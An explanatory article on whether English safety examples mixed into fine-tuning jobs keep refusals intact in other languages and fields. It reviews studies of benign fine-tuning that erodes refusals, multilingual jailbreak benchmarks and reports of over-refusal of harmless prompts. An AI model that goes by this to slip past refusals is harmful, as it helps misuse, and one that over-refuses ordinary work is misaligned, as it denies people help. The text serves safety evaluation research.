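# Do English, general-purpose safety examples protect fine-tuned language models in other languages and specialist fields?

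## How safety examples enter a customer's fine-tuning job

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples that serve one purpose. A bank might fine-tune a general model to answer account questions in Hindi, and a hospital might fine-tune one to summarise discharge letters. Several companies sell this as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and has since counted hundreds of thousands of models that customers trained with it. Customers can also fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone may download. A model fine-tuned in either way is a customer fine-tune.

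Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests before customers fine-tune them. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, even when the customer's data are harmless. A common remedy is safety mixing, in which the provider or the customer adds safety examples to the training data. Each example pairs a harmful or risky request with the safe answer the developer wants, often a refusal. Many publicly available examples are in English and cover general harms such as violence or fraud, while customers also fine-tune models for other languages, such as Swahili, and specialist fields, such as chemistry. Whether the examples still protect those models depends on how they affect the model during training.

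### What training does with an example

Most customer jobs use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The customer supplies prompts together with the responses the model ought to have given. For each pair, the training program computes how improbable the model finds the desired response, then nudges the weights so that it becomes less improbable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as

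$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), $u_i$ the user's message, $a_i$ the desired response and $m$ the number of examples. The starting weights are $\theta$, and training searches for the change $\Delta\theta$. Each term in the sum is a loss, which is near zero when the model is almost certain to give the desired response and grows as that response becomes less likely.

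This formula has no separate term for refusals, so if the customer's data contain no harmful requests, the loss does not rise when the model stops refusing them. The change $\Delta\theta$ can damage refusals as a side effect, and the customer's loss curve will still look normal.

Customer datasets can be small. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and suggests starting with 50, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. But Amazon Web Services, in its own *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, recommends thousands to tens of thousands of examples per task for Amazon's Nova models.

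Providers also economise on the weights they train. A large model keeps billions of weights in big matrices, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original matrix $W$ fixed while training two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds on top:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, LoRA instead trains 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Microsoft uses LoRA for the fine-tuning it sells (*Customize a model with fine-tuning*), and AWS recommends it to customers with very little data. LoRA takes less computation, but it still changes the model's behaviour because the added matrices affect every answer, even though the original weights are frozen.

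### How harmless data weakens refusals

A model first learns to predict text from an enormous general collection, and it learns to refuse requests mostly in the training that follows. Amazon (2025) reports that its first Nova models went through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then training on human judgements of which of several answers is better. For the second Nova generation, AWS puts safety training in the last of four stages. A customer's fine-tuning job follows that stage and makes the same kind of weight updates.

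Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can easily undo part of a model's safety training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The share graded 5, one version of the harmful compliance rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model answers), rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, another harmless public dataset, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The researchers suggest two explanations without deciding between them. The model may forget its safety training as new material overwrites it, or training on data that reward helpfulness on every request may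 conflict with its training to refuse some.

Those models are old, but newer ones show the same effect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the Dolly experiment on Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models and again found a substantial rise in harmfulness. This happened even with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The experiment also used a learning rate (the size of each weight update) 50 times the default that AWS gives for LoRA on Nova. Qi and colleagues had found that larger learning rates generally do more damage, so a customer who keeps to cautious defaults may well see a smaller drop in safety. The drop itself is well established, but its size depends a good deal on how the model is fine-tuned.

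### The mixing objective

Qi and colleagues suggested that providers who control the training could add mandatory safety data to every customer's job. In its simplest form this gives the loss two parts:

$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\, L_{\text{customer}}(\theta) + \rho\, L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

Adding safety examples to a customer's fine-tuning job changes the training loss to $(1-\rho)L_{\text{customer}} + \rho L_{\text{safety}}$, where $L_{\text{customer}}$ is the average loss on the customer's examples, $L_{\text{safety}}$ is the average loss on the safety examples, and $\rho$ is the mixing share, the fraction of training examples that are safety examples. With $\rho = 0$, the job is ordinary fine-tuning. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method that has the model generate its own safety examples, fixes a total of $N$ training examples and draws $\rho N$ from the safety set and $(1-\rho)N$ from the customer's.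 Ordinary training on the pooled examples then gives the weighted loss on average, so there is no need to compute the two losses separately. The default mixing share in *GR-SAP* is 0.1, or one safety example in every ten training examples.

While the model still refuses the requests in the safety set, the second term, which is the loss on those examples, is close to zero and barely affects training. Once the customer's data begin to erode those refusals, the loss rises and the safety examples push the model more strongly back towards refusing. This is one reason a small share of safety examples can have an effect.

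The nominal share of safety examples, $\rho$, can overstate their weight in the loss, though. Many training programs average the loss over tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and refusals tend to be short. If 10% of the examples are refusals of 30 tokens each and the customer's answers run to 300, the refusals supply only about 1% of the tokens.

Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues to their own Alpaca fine-tuning job. The harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. The best result reversed a little under half of the increase in harmfulness caused by fine-tuning, and going from 500 examples to 1,000 didn't help further. Qi and colleagues had expected the examples to fall short of restoring the original model's safety, because that model had learned to refuse through reinforcement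 learning from human feedback, a longer process than imitating a few hundred refusals.

Raising $\rho$ further can increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and weaken the model's general abilities. In work on *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, the developers increased the refusal examples to 1,539 without adding general data, whose share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled. They then varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%. The model refused every harmful test request up to 30% and slightly fewer beyond that, but each point rests on 16 requests, so a single answer changes the score by about six percentage points. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports the same trade-off in an experiment that held 4,000 safety examples fixed and added between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. More general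 data preserved the model's abilities better but reduced the gain in safety. Both experiments concern a developer's own safety training, whereas a customer's job starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests, so they indicate the direction of the trade-off but not the best value of $\rho$.

Adding more safety examples does not always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) reports that models trained on school mathematics became much safer with a few examples from Aegis, a public safety dataset, but less safe as the share from another, BeaverTails, grew. The researchers attribute the second result to noisy examples. How well the safety examples match the customer's task also matters. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even four times as much general safety data as task data did not reliably prevent a failure involving private information.

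### A documented case: Amazon's Nova Forge

Few providers publish what they mix into a customer's fine-tuning job. Amazon is a partial exception. Its Nova Forge service lets customers blend their own data with the data Amazon used to train Nova, and AWS publishes example recipes with percentages.

In the recipe for Nova 1.0 text models, customer data make up 50% of the mix. Amazon's data fill the other half, which the recipe divides into ten categories. Chat takes 51% of that half, instruction-following 13% and translation 9%. The category "rai", for responsible AI, takes 1%. The mixing share is therefore

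$$\rho = 0.50 \times 0.01 = 0.005$$

or 0.5% of the whole. The Nova 2.0 text recipe has 1% "rai" and another 0.5% "reasoning-rai", examples in which the model reasons through ethical decisions.

| Example recipe | Customer data | Safety categories, as share of Amazon's half | Mixing share $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0 text | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nova 2.0 text | 50% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Nova 1.0 images and video | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
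| Nova 2.0 images and video | 50% | none listed | not stated |

With AWS's sample settings for Nova 2.0, a job runs for 100 steps of 32 examples, or 3,200 in all. If the percentages refer to examples (AWS does not specify), that job would include about 24 safety examples under the text recipe, or one in every four or five steps. AWS does not say whether Amazon's chat and instruction-following data also contain refusals, so 24 could be an undercount. *GR-SAP*'s default share would put 320 safety examples into a job of the same size.

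Even a tiny share of safety examples may help. Qi and colleagues removed more than a third of the damage by adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so if they trained on all of it, the safety examples made up roughly 0.5% of the mix, the same share as in the Nova 1.0 text recipe. But they used a different model and different safety data, and AWS publishes no measurement of how its "rai" share affects refusals.

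Amazon has measured how mixing its own data into a customer's fine-tuning job affects a model's general ability. According to AWS News' *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026), a summary of a company blog post, fine-tuning Nova 2 Lite on customer data alone cut its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 0.75 to 0.47. With 25% Amazon data, accuracy was 0.74, but the model improved less on the customer's own task, by 12 points instead of 17. This is good evidence that mixing prevents forgetting, but it doesn't show that mixing preserves safety, because a model can keep its knowledge of chemistry and still become more likely to help people misuse it.

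Customers decide whether to mix. AWS advises those who care only about performance on their own tasks to fine-tune the final model without mixing. Qi and colleagues tested essentially this situation, an aligned model fine-tuned on task data with no safety examples, although AWS says it also uses "a robust adaptation method", which it does not describe, to limit changes to safety. AWS advises customers who also want good general performance to mix and to start from an earlier version of the model that has not yet been through safety training. That version has no existing refusals to preserve, so the "rai" examples have to help build them from scratch, which is much harder for examples that make up half a percent of the data. AWS leaves testing of the finished application to the customer.

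### Checks after training

Providers can also test a customer's fine-tuned model after training. OpenAI tests each one in 13 categories of harm, including hate, self-harm instructions and illicit acts, and blocks the model from deployment if too many examples fail in any one category. A log that a customer included in the OpenAI forum post *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that the safety evaluation started after training had ended and the new model had been created.

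Before training, Microsoft's Azure cloud service screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the model and looks for the same four harms. Azure records only whether the model can be deployed. Microsoft describes this process in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a page from when GPT-4o and GPT-4 were the most advanced models it let customers fine-tune.

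Screening the data cannot catch the problem that Qi and colleagues found, because Alpaca and Dolly contain nothing that should be rejected. Testing the fine-tuned model can catch it if the test includes the right questions, but testing does not repair the model. When a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories fell short and suggests retraining with additional data for those categories, so the customer ends up having to mix in the safety examples.

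OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, shut out inactive ones on 2 July, and will not let any customer start a job from 6 January 2027. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft still lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for customers to tune, along with open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 32B.

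### Which languages and fields the safeguards cover

The providers' fine-tuning guides give little information about the languages or subject fields covered by their safety examples and tests. AWS describes the "rai" category as cases that emphasise ethical principles and safety, but doesn't specify its languages or subject fields. Amazon reports that Nova's training data as a whole came from over 200 languages, with particular emphasis on 15, which include Hindi but not Swahili. This doesn't show which languages the safety examples are in. OpenAI defines its 13 test categories without naming the languages of the test requests. None of the categories is specific to medicine or chemistry, though "advice" and "illicit" could include questions from either field.

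Microsoft discloses more in its note on the risk and safety evaluations it offers customers, which describes them as "best used with the English domain". Microsoft compared the automated grader with human graders on 500 English texts and warns that the findings might not hold in other languages. It also recommends that domain experts review the results. The note does not mention the check on customer fine-tunes, but Microsoft says that this check uses Azure's "built-in risk and safety metrics", so the two probably share components. If they do, a customer's Hindi fine-tune could pass a test that Microsoft validated only in English. A separate filter screens Azure's prompts and answers during use. Its developers trained and tested it in eight languages, including Japanese and Portuguese but not Hindi or Swahili, according to *Unlocking Creativity with Azure OpenAI*, a trade book from Packt.

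So a customer who tunes a model in Swahili, or on pharmacology, generally cannot find out from these documents whether any safety example or test request resembled what the model's users will ask. This matters because $L_{\text{safety}}$, in the mixing objective, covers only the examples in the safety set. If all of them are in English, the loss does not measure whether the model still refuses in Swahili, and Swahili refusals survive only to the extent that they depend on the same weights as English ones. Safety transfer is protection beyond what the examples covered. Transfer across languages means that a model trained to refuse in English during fine-tuning also goes on refusing in Hindi or Swahili. Transfer across fields means that it also goes on refusing dangerous requests in medicine or chemistry, which may look nothing like the violence and fraud in a general safety set.

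## How refusals are tested across languages, and what the tests found

Researchers test whether a model refuses as reliably in Swahili as in English by giving it the same harmful requests in both languages and comparing how often it complies. Many models already refuse less reliably in some languages before any customer fine-tunes them, so measuring how fine-tuning affected a model's refusals in Swahili means comparing its Swahili compliance rates before and after.

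### How a test works

A test begins with harmful requests in one language. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to get harmful answers from a model. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages to create a test set called MultiJail, and other native speakers checked a sample, aiming for a pass rate above 97%. The paper grouped the nine languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese are high-resource (over 1% of the archive), Arabic, Korean and Thai are medium-resource, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are low-resource (under 0.1%).

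The model answers every request, and a judge then labels the answers. Deng and colleagues translated each answer into English with Google Translate and had GPT-4 label it unsafe if it contained harmful content or did what the request asked, safe if it refused or stayed harmless, and invalid if it was irrelevant or incoherent. In a pilot, GPT-4 agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some newer tests skip the translation into English. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that judging was more accurate without translation in preliminary experiments.

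The harmful compliance rate in a language $L$ is then

$$\text{rate}_L = \frac{U_L}{S_L + U_L + I_L}$$

where $S_L$, $U_L$ and $I_L$ are the numbers of safe, unsafe and invalid answers.

XSafety, the other early test set, is much larger, with 200 items for each of 14 safety issues in each of ten languages, or 28,000 in total. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, took most of the items from a Chinese test set and removed those tied to Chinese culture. Google Translate produced the first drafts in the other languages, and professional translators changed 15.5% of them in one round of proofreading and 3.4% in the next. ChatGPT judged most of the models' answers, and human annotators who checked 1,400 of its verdicts found 88.5% of them correct.

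### The first results

In both 2023 tests, every model complied more often outside English. These are the MultiJail rates for plain requests, with no added instructions meant to get around refusals:

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

In English, ChatGPT gave two harmful answers out of 315 and GPT-4 gave three, a difference too small to show that GPT-4 was any worse. The rise from English to the low-resource languages is far too large to dismiss as chance.

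XSafety covers only widely spoken languages, and there too models gave more unsafe responses outside English. ChatGPT's responses were unsafe 1.0% of the time in English and 15.9% on average in the other nine languages, reaching 37.4% in Bengali. For Vicuna, an open model, the rate was 6.0% in English and averaged 33.4% in the others. Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 had higher rates in English than these two models, and their averages in the other languages were eight or nine points higher still.

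### The gap in newer models

In more recent tests, the size of the gap depends mostly on the model. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 newer models in *ROK-FORTRESS*. On average, the models complied with 24.5% of requests in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, this time including English. This difference could be due to chance, but the gap varied widely between models. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found similar variation with RefusEU, their own set of 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages.

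| Model | Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | MultiJail, low- minus high-resource | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | MultiJail, low- minus high-resource | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MultiJail, low- minus high-resource | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | MultiJail, low- minus high-resource | +8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail, low- minus high-resource | +17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | RefusEU, Latvian minus English | +2.4 |
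| Llama 3.1 8B | RefusEU, Latvian minus English | +34.0 |

The gap between languages has nearly closed in several of the strongest models. Lee and colleagues write that it is within one point for all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is larger. The gap remains large in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model of the kind people can fine-tune cheaply. Before any further fine-tuning, that model complied with 0.6% of RefusEU's requests in English and 34.55% in Latvian. Size isn't the whole explanation, since Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and still has a clear gap.

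Some models comply with harmful requests more often in English than in other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.9 million answers to MultiJail from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. In 22 configurations, the compliance rate was highest in English. Grok models complied with 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A configuration is one model at one sampling setting, so the same model can be counted more than once. The 22 include all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones, so the pattern is less common than the count suggests. Many GPT models showed the older pattern, complying most often in Swahili or Javanese.

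The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found a moderate gap between English and other languages when AI safety institutes and other public bodies tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, and results in every language were within roughly 10–15% of the English ones. Protection tended to be weaker outside English, even in Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of text. Results are also mixed for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) reports no clear language differences for GPT-5.1, more harmful compliance in French, Ukrainian and Urdu for Gemini 3 Flash, and less in Hindi and Telugu for Qwen3-Next.

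*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 50 studies that a safety gap between English and other languages persists. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that safety training can degrade outside English. This warning is fair for someone about to fine-tune a small open model, but it is too broad for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, at least on MultiJail's requests.

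### What distorts the numbers

Translation quality seems to matter less than one might expect when native speakers translate the requests. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder each request was to handle safely in a given language than its English difficulty would predict. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in this extra difficulty, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme cases. Test sets that rely on machine translation alone are riskier. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, reports that such translations often shift the meaning or introduce grammatical errors. Even a correct translation can sound foreign. Vij and colleagues note that leaving English names in a translated request makes it a mixed-language request, which is a weaker test of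 the target language.

The automated judge is a bigger worry, because one that works well in English may do worse in other languages. Of the 42 studies in that review with an experimental evaluation, 26 used only automated grading. Lee and colleagues compared 14 judge models with human graders on the same tasks in English and in Korean translation, and 13 of the models agreed less with the humans in Korean. Claude Opus 4.5, the best judge in English, dropped from a kappa of 0.80 to 0.65. *IndicSafe* (2026), a South Asian test, reports a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual auditors.

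Zhang and colleagues report better agreement, 0.80 to 0.83 for GPT-5.2 across ten languages. However, native speakers checked only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers. For the other non-English languages, the graders checking the judge relied on Google Translate, so translation errors could have misled them.

A more capable judge is not always better either. Wang and colleagues had people judge 100 XSafety answers on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed. ChatGPT was right on 76, mostly because GPT-4 had labelled safe answers unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges also disagree strongly in English about what makes an answer safe. Some answers are hard for anyone to grade. In Swahili, Telugu, Malay and other languages, Vij and colleagues saw models open with a warning and then give partial harmful instructions.

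Incoherent answers can change a rate even when the judge makes no mistakes. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) gives the full counts for Llama 3 8B on MultiJail. In English, GPT-4o found nine unsafe answers and no invalid ones. In Swahili it found 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. The usual formula, which keeps invalid answers in the denominator, gives

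$$\frac{129}{88 + 129 + 94} \approx 41\%$$

Without the invalid answers, the rate is $129/217$, or about 59%. The first figure counts garbled text as safe. Garbled text is harmless, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse.

This matters for customer fine-tunes because fine-tuning can change how well a model writes. A customer who trains Llama 3 8B on good Swahili might turn some of those 94 garbled answers into fluent ones, some of them harmful. The harmful compliance rate would then rise even though the model was no more willing to help. Fine-tuning that damaged the model's Swahili could lower the rate without making the model any less willing. The problem is smaller in stronger models. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok's low rates outside English came from failing to understand the requests, and found signs of that in only 2.2% of answers.

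### Language consistency and over-refusal

A model can also answer in the wrong language. The harmful compliance rate doesn't measure this, so Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani also measure language consistency, the share of answers written in the language of the request. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, for example, complied with no more than 2% of RefusEU's harmful requests in any language, the best result among the models they compared. But it almost always refused with the same short English sentence, whatever the language of the request. A Latvian speaker who can't read English would get no harmful help, but also no explanation or pointer to support.

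Language consistency does not measure safety, since a model that answers Latvian requests with harmful instructions in Latvian scores 100%. It also misses language mixing within an answer if the measuring tool assigns one language to the whole answer. Vij and colleagues found answers that mixed languages in every test language except English and French. In Malay and Cantonese, the models sometimes drifted into closely related languages.

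Over-refusal needs its own test, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero. Lee and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that used similar keywords, and measured over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts the model refused. Solar Open, a Korean model, had one of the lower harmful compliance rates but refused about 19% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model. Three other Korean models almost never refused harmless prompts but gave harmful answers more often than most models.

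In the same study, the wording of the requests affected the comparison between languages. The main test used elaborate prompts written to get around refusals, and most models gave less harmful answers to the Korean versions. When the researchers reduced the prompts to direct requests, the Korean advantage shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. They suggest the advantage came partly from prompts specialised for English. Korean answers were also about half as long as English ones on average, which may have lowered their harm scores, because a longer answer has more room to meet the grading criteria.

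### How much fine-tunes differ by chance

Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model twice, once with safety examples and once without, and the two versions' harmful compliance rates differ by five percentage points. The safety examples may have caused the difference, or it may be luck. A number called the random seed controls the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Models also usually pick their words with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much.

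Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much these choices matter. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on versions of Dolly and Alpaca that each had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained with LoRA for five epochs (full passes through the data), saved a checkpoint after each one, and repeated every job with five seeds, which produced 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from training Llama on its own answers to the same questions. They tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, an English refusal test with 44 categories of risk.

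Fine-tuning on the human-written datasets made both models substantially more compliant in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama's harmful compliance rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, though the training was otherwise identical.

Results also varied when the same checkpoint took the full test five times at a temperature of 0.7, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A higher temperature raised Llama's average rate but had no clear effect on Mistral's. Longer training either raised the rate or left it at its new, higher level, whereas Qi and colleagues had seen a small decrease between one epoch and five. Training Llama on its own answers weakened refusals far less than training it on human ones, which suggests that new content does more harm than the fine-tuning process itself.

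Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. The resulting models were safer than the original on average, but their safety, too, varied a lot between random seeds. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after training, which would make it hard to tell how the customer's data affected safety.

The paper sets no threshold for a trustworthy difference, but one can be estimated roughly from its widest spread, which is nine percentage points across five runs. The standard deviation in that case is probably about four points. Two single fine-tunes would then often differ by five points by chance, and a difference would have to reach about 11 points before chance would produce it less than one time in 20. With five seeds on each side, a difference of about five points between the averages would meet the same standard. This standard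 is cautious because it comes from the noisiest case in the study. Rates close to zero have less room to vary, so smaller differences can count there. On RefusEU, a rise from 1% to 4% in one language means 42 more harmful answers, which is hard to attribute to sampling luck, although a second seed would still be a sensible check.

Tests in low-resource languages probably need to be repeated more often than tests in English. Fraser and colleagues tested only English, but Zhang and colleagues asked for ten answers to every request and found that models wavered between refusing and complying more often in low-resource languages. A single run is therefore least reliable in the languages where people most want to know whether protection carried over. Of the 43 studies in the review, 36 tested only existing models and so don't address fine-tuning.

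Nearly all these tests measure only whether a model refuses, and a missing refusal does not always mean a harmful answer. Fraser and colleagues describe a fine-tuned Llama that did not refuse a request for insults, but answered with a harmless remark about the economy. The tests also miss other behaviour that safety examples can teach. A customer's Hindi model could keep all its refusals but become more willing to agree with a user's mistaken belief about a medicine. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing multilingual benchmarks for treating safety as a yes-or-no matter of refusal. It instead measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, which also avoids the problem of garbled text.

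## What harmless fine-tuning in one language does to refusals in others

Fraser and colleagues showed how harmless English data weakens English refusals. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless data in another language, such as Hindi, weakens refusals in that language and in English. They used nine languages and six small open-weight models, and the results depended heavily on the model. In the worst case they report for English requests, training a Gemma model on ordinary Hindi examples raised its compliance with harmful requests from less than a third to more than three quarters.

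### One dataset in nine languages

The training data began as 1,000 harmless English examples, each with an instruction and a response. A language model translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Danish, Greek, Tagalog and Irish. All nine versions had the same content, so the topics of the examples can't explain a difference between, say, the Hindi and Greek fine-tunes, but the translations still can. The first Hindi version kept too many English words, and the researchers had to rewrite the translation model's instructions to get everyday Hindi.

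They then fine-tuned two sizes each of Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using LoRA and, in the main experiments, a single pass through the data. They evaluated 357 models on SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the fine-tuning data. They translated the requests with Google Translate because language models often refused to do it. Native speakers read all 440 in each language and rewrote any that had the wrong meaning. The translation model NLLB then translated the answers into English for the SORRY-Bench judge.

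The judge's definition of compliance matters for some of the results. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. It counts everything else, including nonsense, as a refusal. Its judge, a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on human labels, agreed well with people (kappa 0.81). Compliance rates are higher on *SORRY-Bench* than on MultiJail, partly because *SORRY-Bench* includes requests that most models answer, such as those for legal advice. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the *SORRY-Bench* requests.

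### Three small models, three outcomes

The table gives harmful compliance rates for the smallest model in each family. The last two columns differ in $\alpha/r$, the factor that scales LoRA's added matrices. Hawkins and colleagues used 8 in their main experiments and 2 as a gentler alternative.

| Model | Tuned in | Tested in | Before | After, $\alpha/r = 2$ | After, $\alpha/r = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
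| Gemma 3 1B | English | English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | English | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | English | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | Portuguese | 17.7% | 42.5% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | Hindi | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | English | 34.5% | 42.1% | 49.5% |
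| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | English | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | Portuguese | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | Hindi | 23.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | English | 83.2% | 68.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | English | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | Portuguese | 65.7% | 47.9% | 43.0% |
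| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | Hindi | 42.3% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

Gemma 3 1B became more compliant in every case, but these are among its worst results. The researchers chose it for the comparison of settings because it had drifted most, and they chose Hindi and Portuguese because those languages had produced its highest compliance rates in the English and local-language tests.

The gentler setting reduced most of Gemma's increases in compliance but didn't eliminate them. Portuguese compliance still more than doubled, from 17.7% to 42.5%, and in Hindi the gentler setting made no difference. Hawkins and colleagues write that every model drifted significantly even at $\alpha/r = 2$, but this overstates the change in Llama. After English tuning, its compliance rate in English rose by half a percentage point, far less than the variation Fraser and colleagues found between random seeds.

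Customers can change other settings besides the multiplier. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 2 7B on Dolly in English. They cut harmful compliance from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better combination of learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation (how many batches the program combines before it updates the weights), without lowering the model's score for following ordinary instructions. The choice of harmless data also mattered. When they trained the model on 15,000 examples from another public dataset, ORCA, it complied with none of the harmful requests. So not every harmless English dataset would cause a jump like Gemma's to 65.5%, and a careful customer might avoid much of it. These experiments were in English, so it is uncertain whether the same care would protect refusals in Portuguese.

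Qwen3 0.6B, by contrast, complied less after every kind of tuning. Before tuning it complied with 83.2% of the English requests, so there were few refusals for tuning to remove. After Hindi tuning, its compliance with Hindi requests fell from 42.3% to 4.8%, but this would be a safety improvement only if the model were really refusing.

### Non-English data usually has a larger effect

To compare languages with different starting points, Hawkins and colleagues divided the compliance rate after tuning by the rate before it:

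$$\text{ratio}_L = \frac{\text{rate}_L(\text{fine-tuned})}{\text{rate}_L(\text{original})}$$

For Gemma 3 1B, this ratio is $65.5/30.2 \approx 2.2$ when the model is tuned and tested in English and $60.3/17.7 \approx 3.4$ in Portuguese. Across the six models, tuning and testing in another language gave a higher ratio than doing both in English in two thirds of cases, and some rates rose fourfold. Where English tuning lowered compliance, mostly in the Qwen models, other languages often lowered it further. Qwen3 0.6B's ratio was about 0.1 for Hindi and 0.8 for English. The researchers conclude that non-English data usually amplifies the effect English data has on a model.

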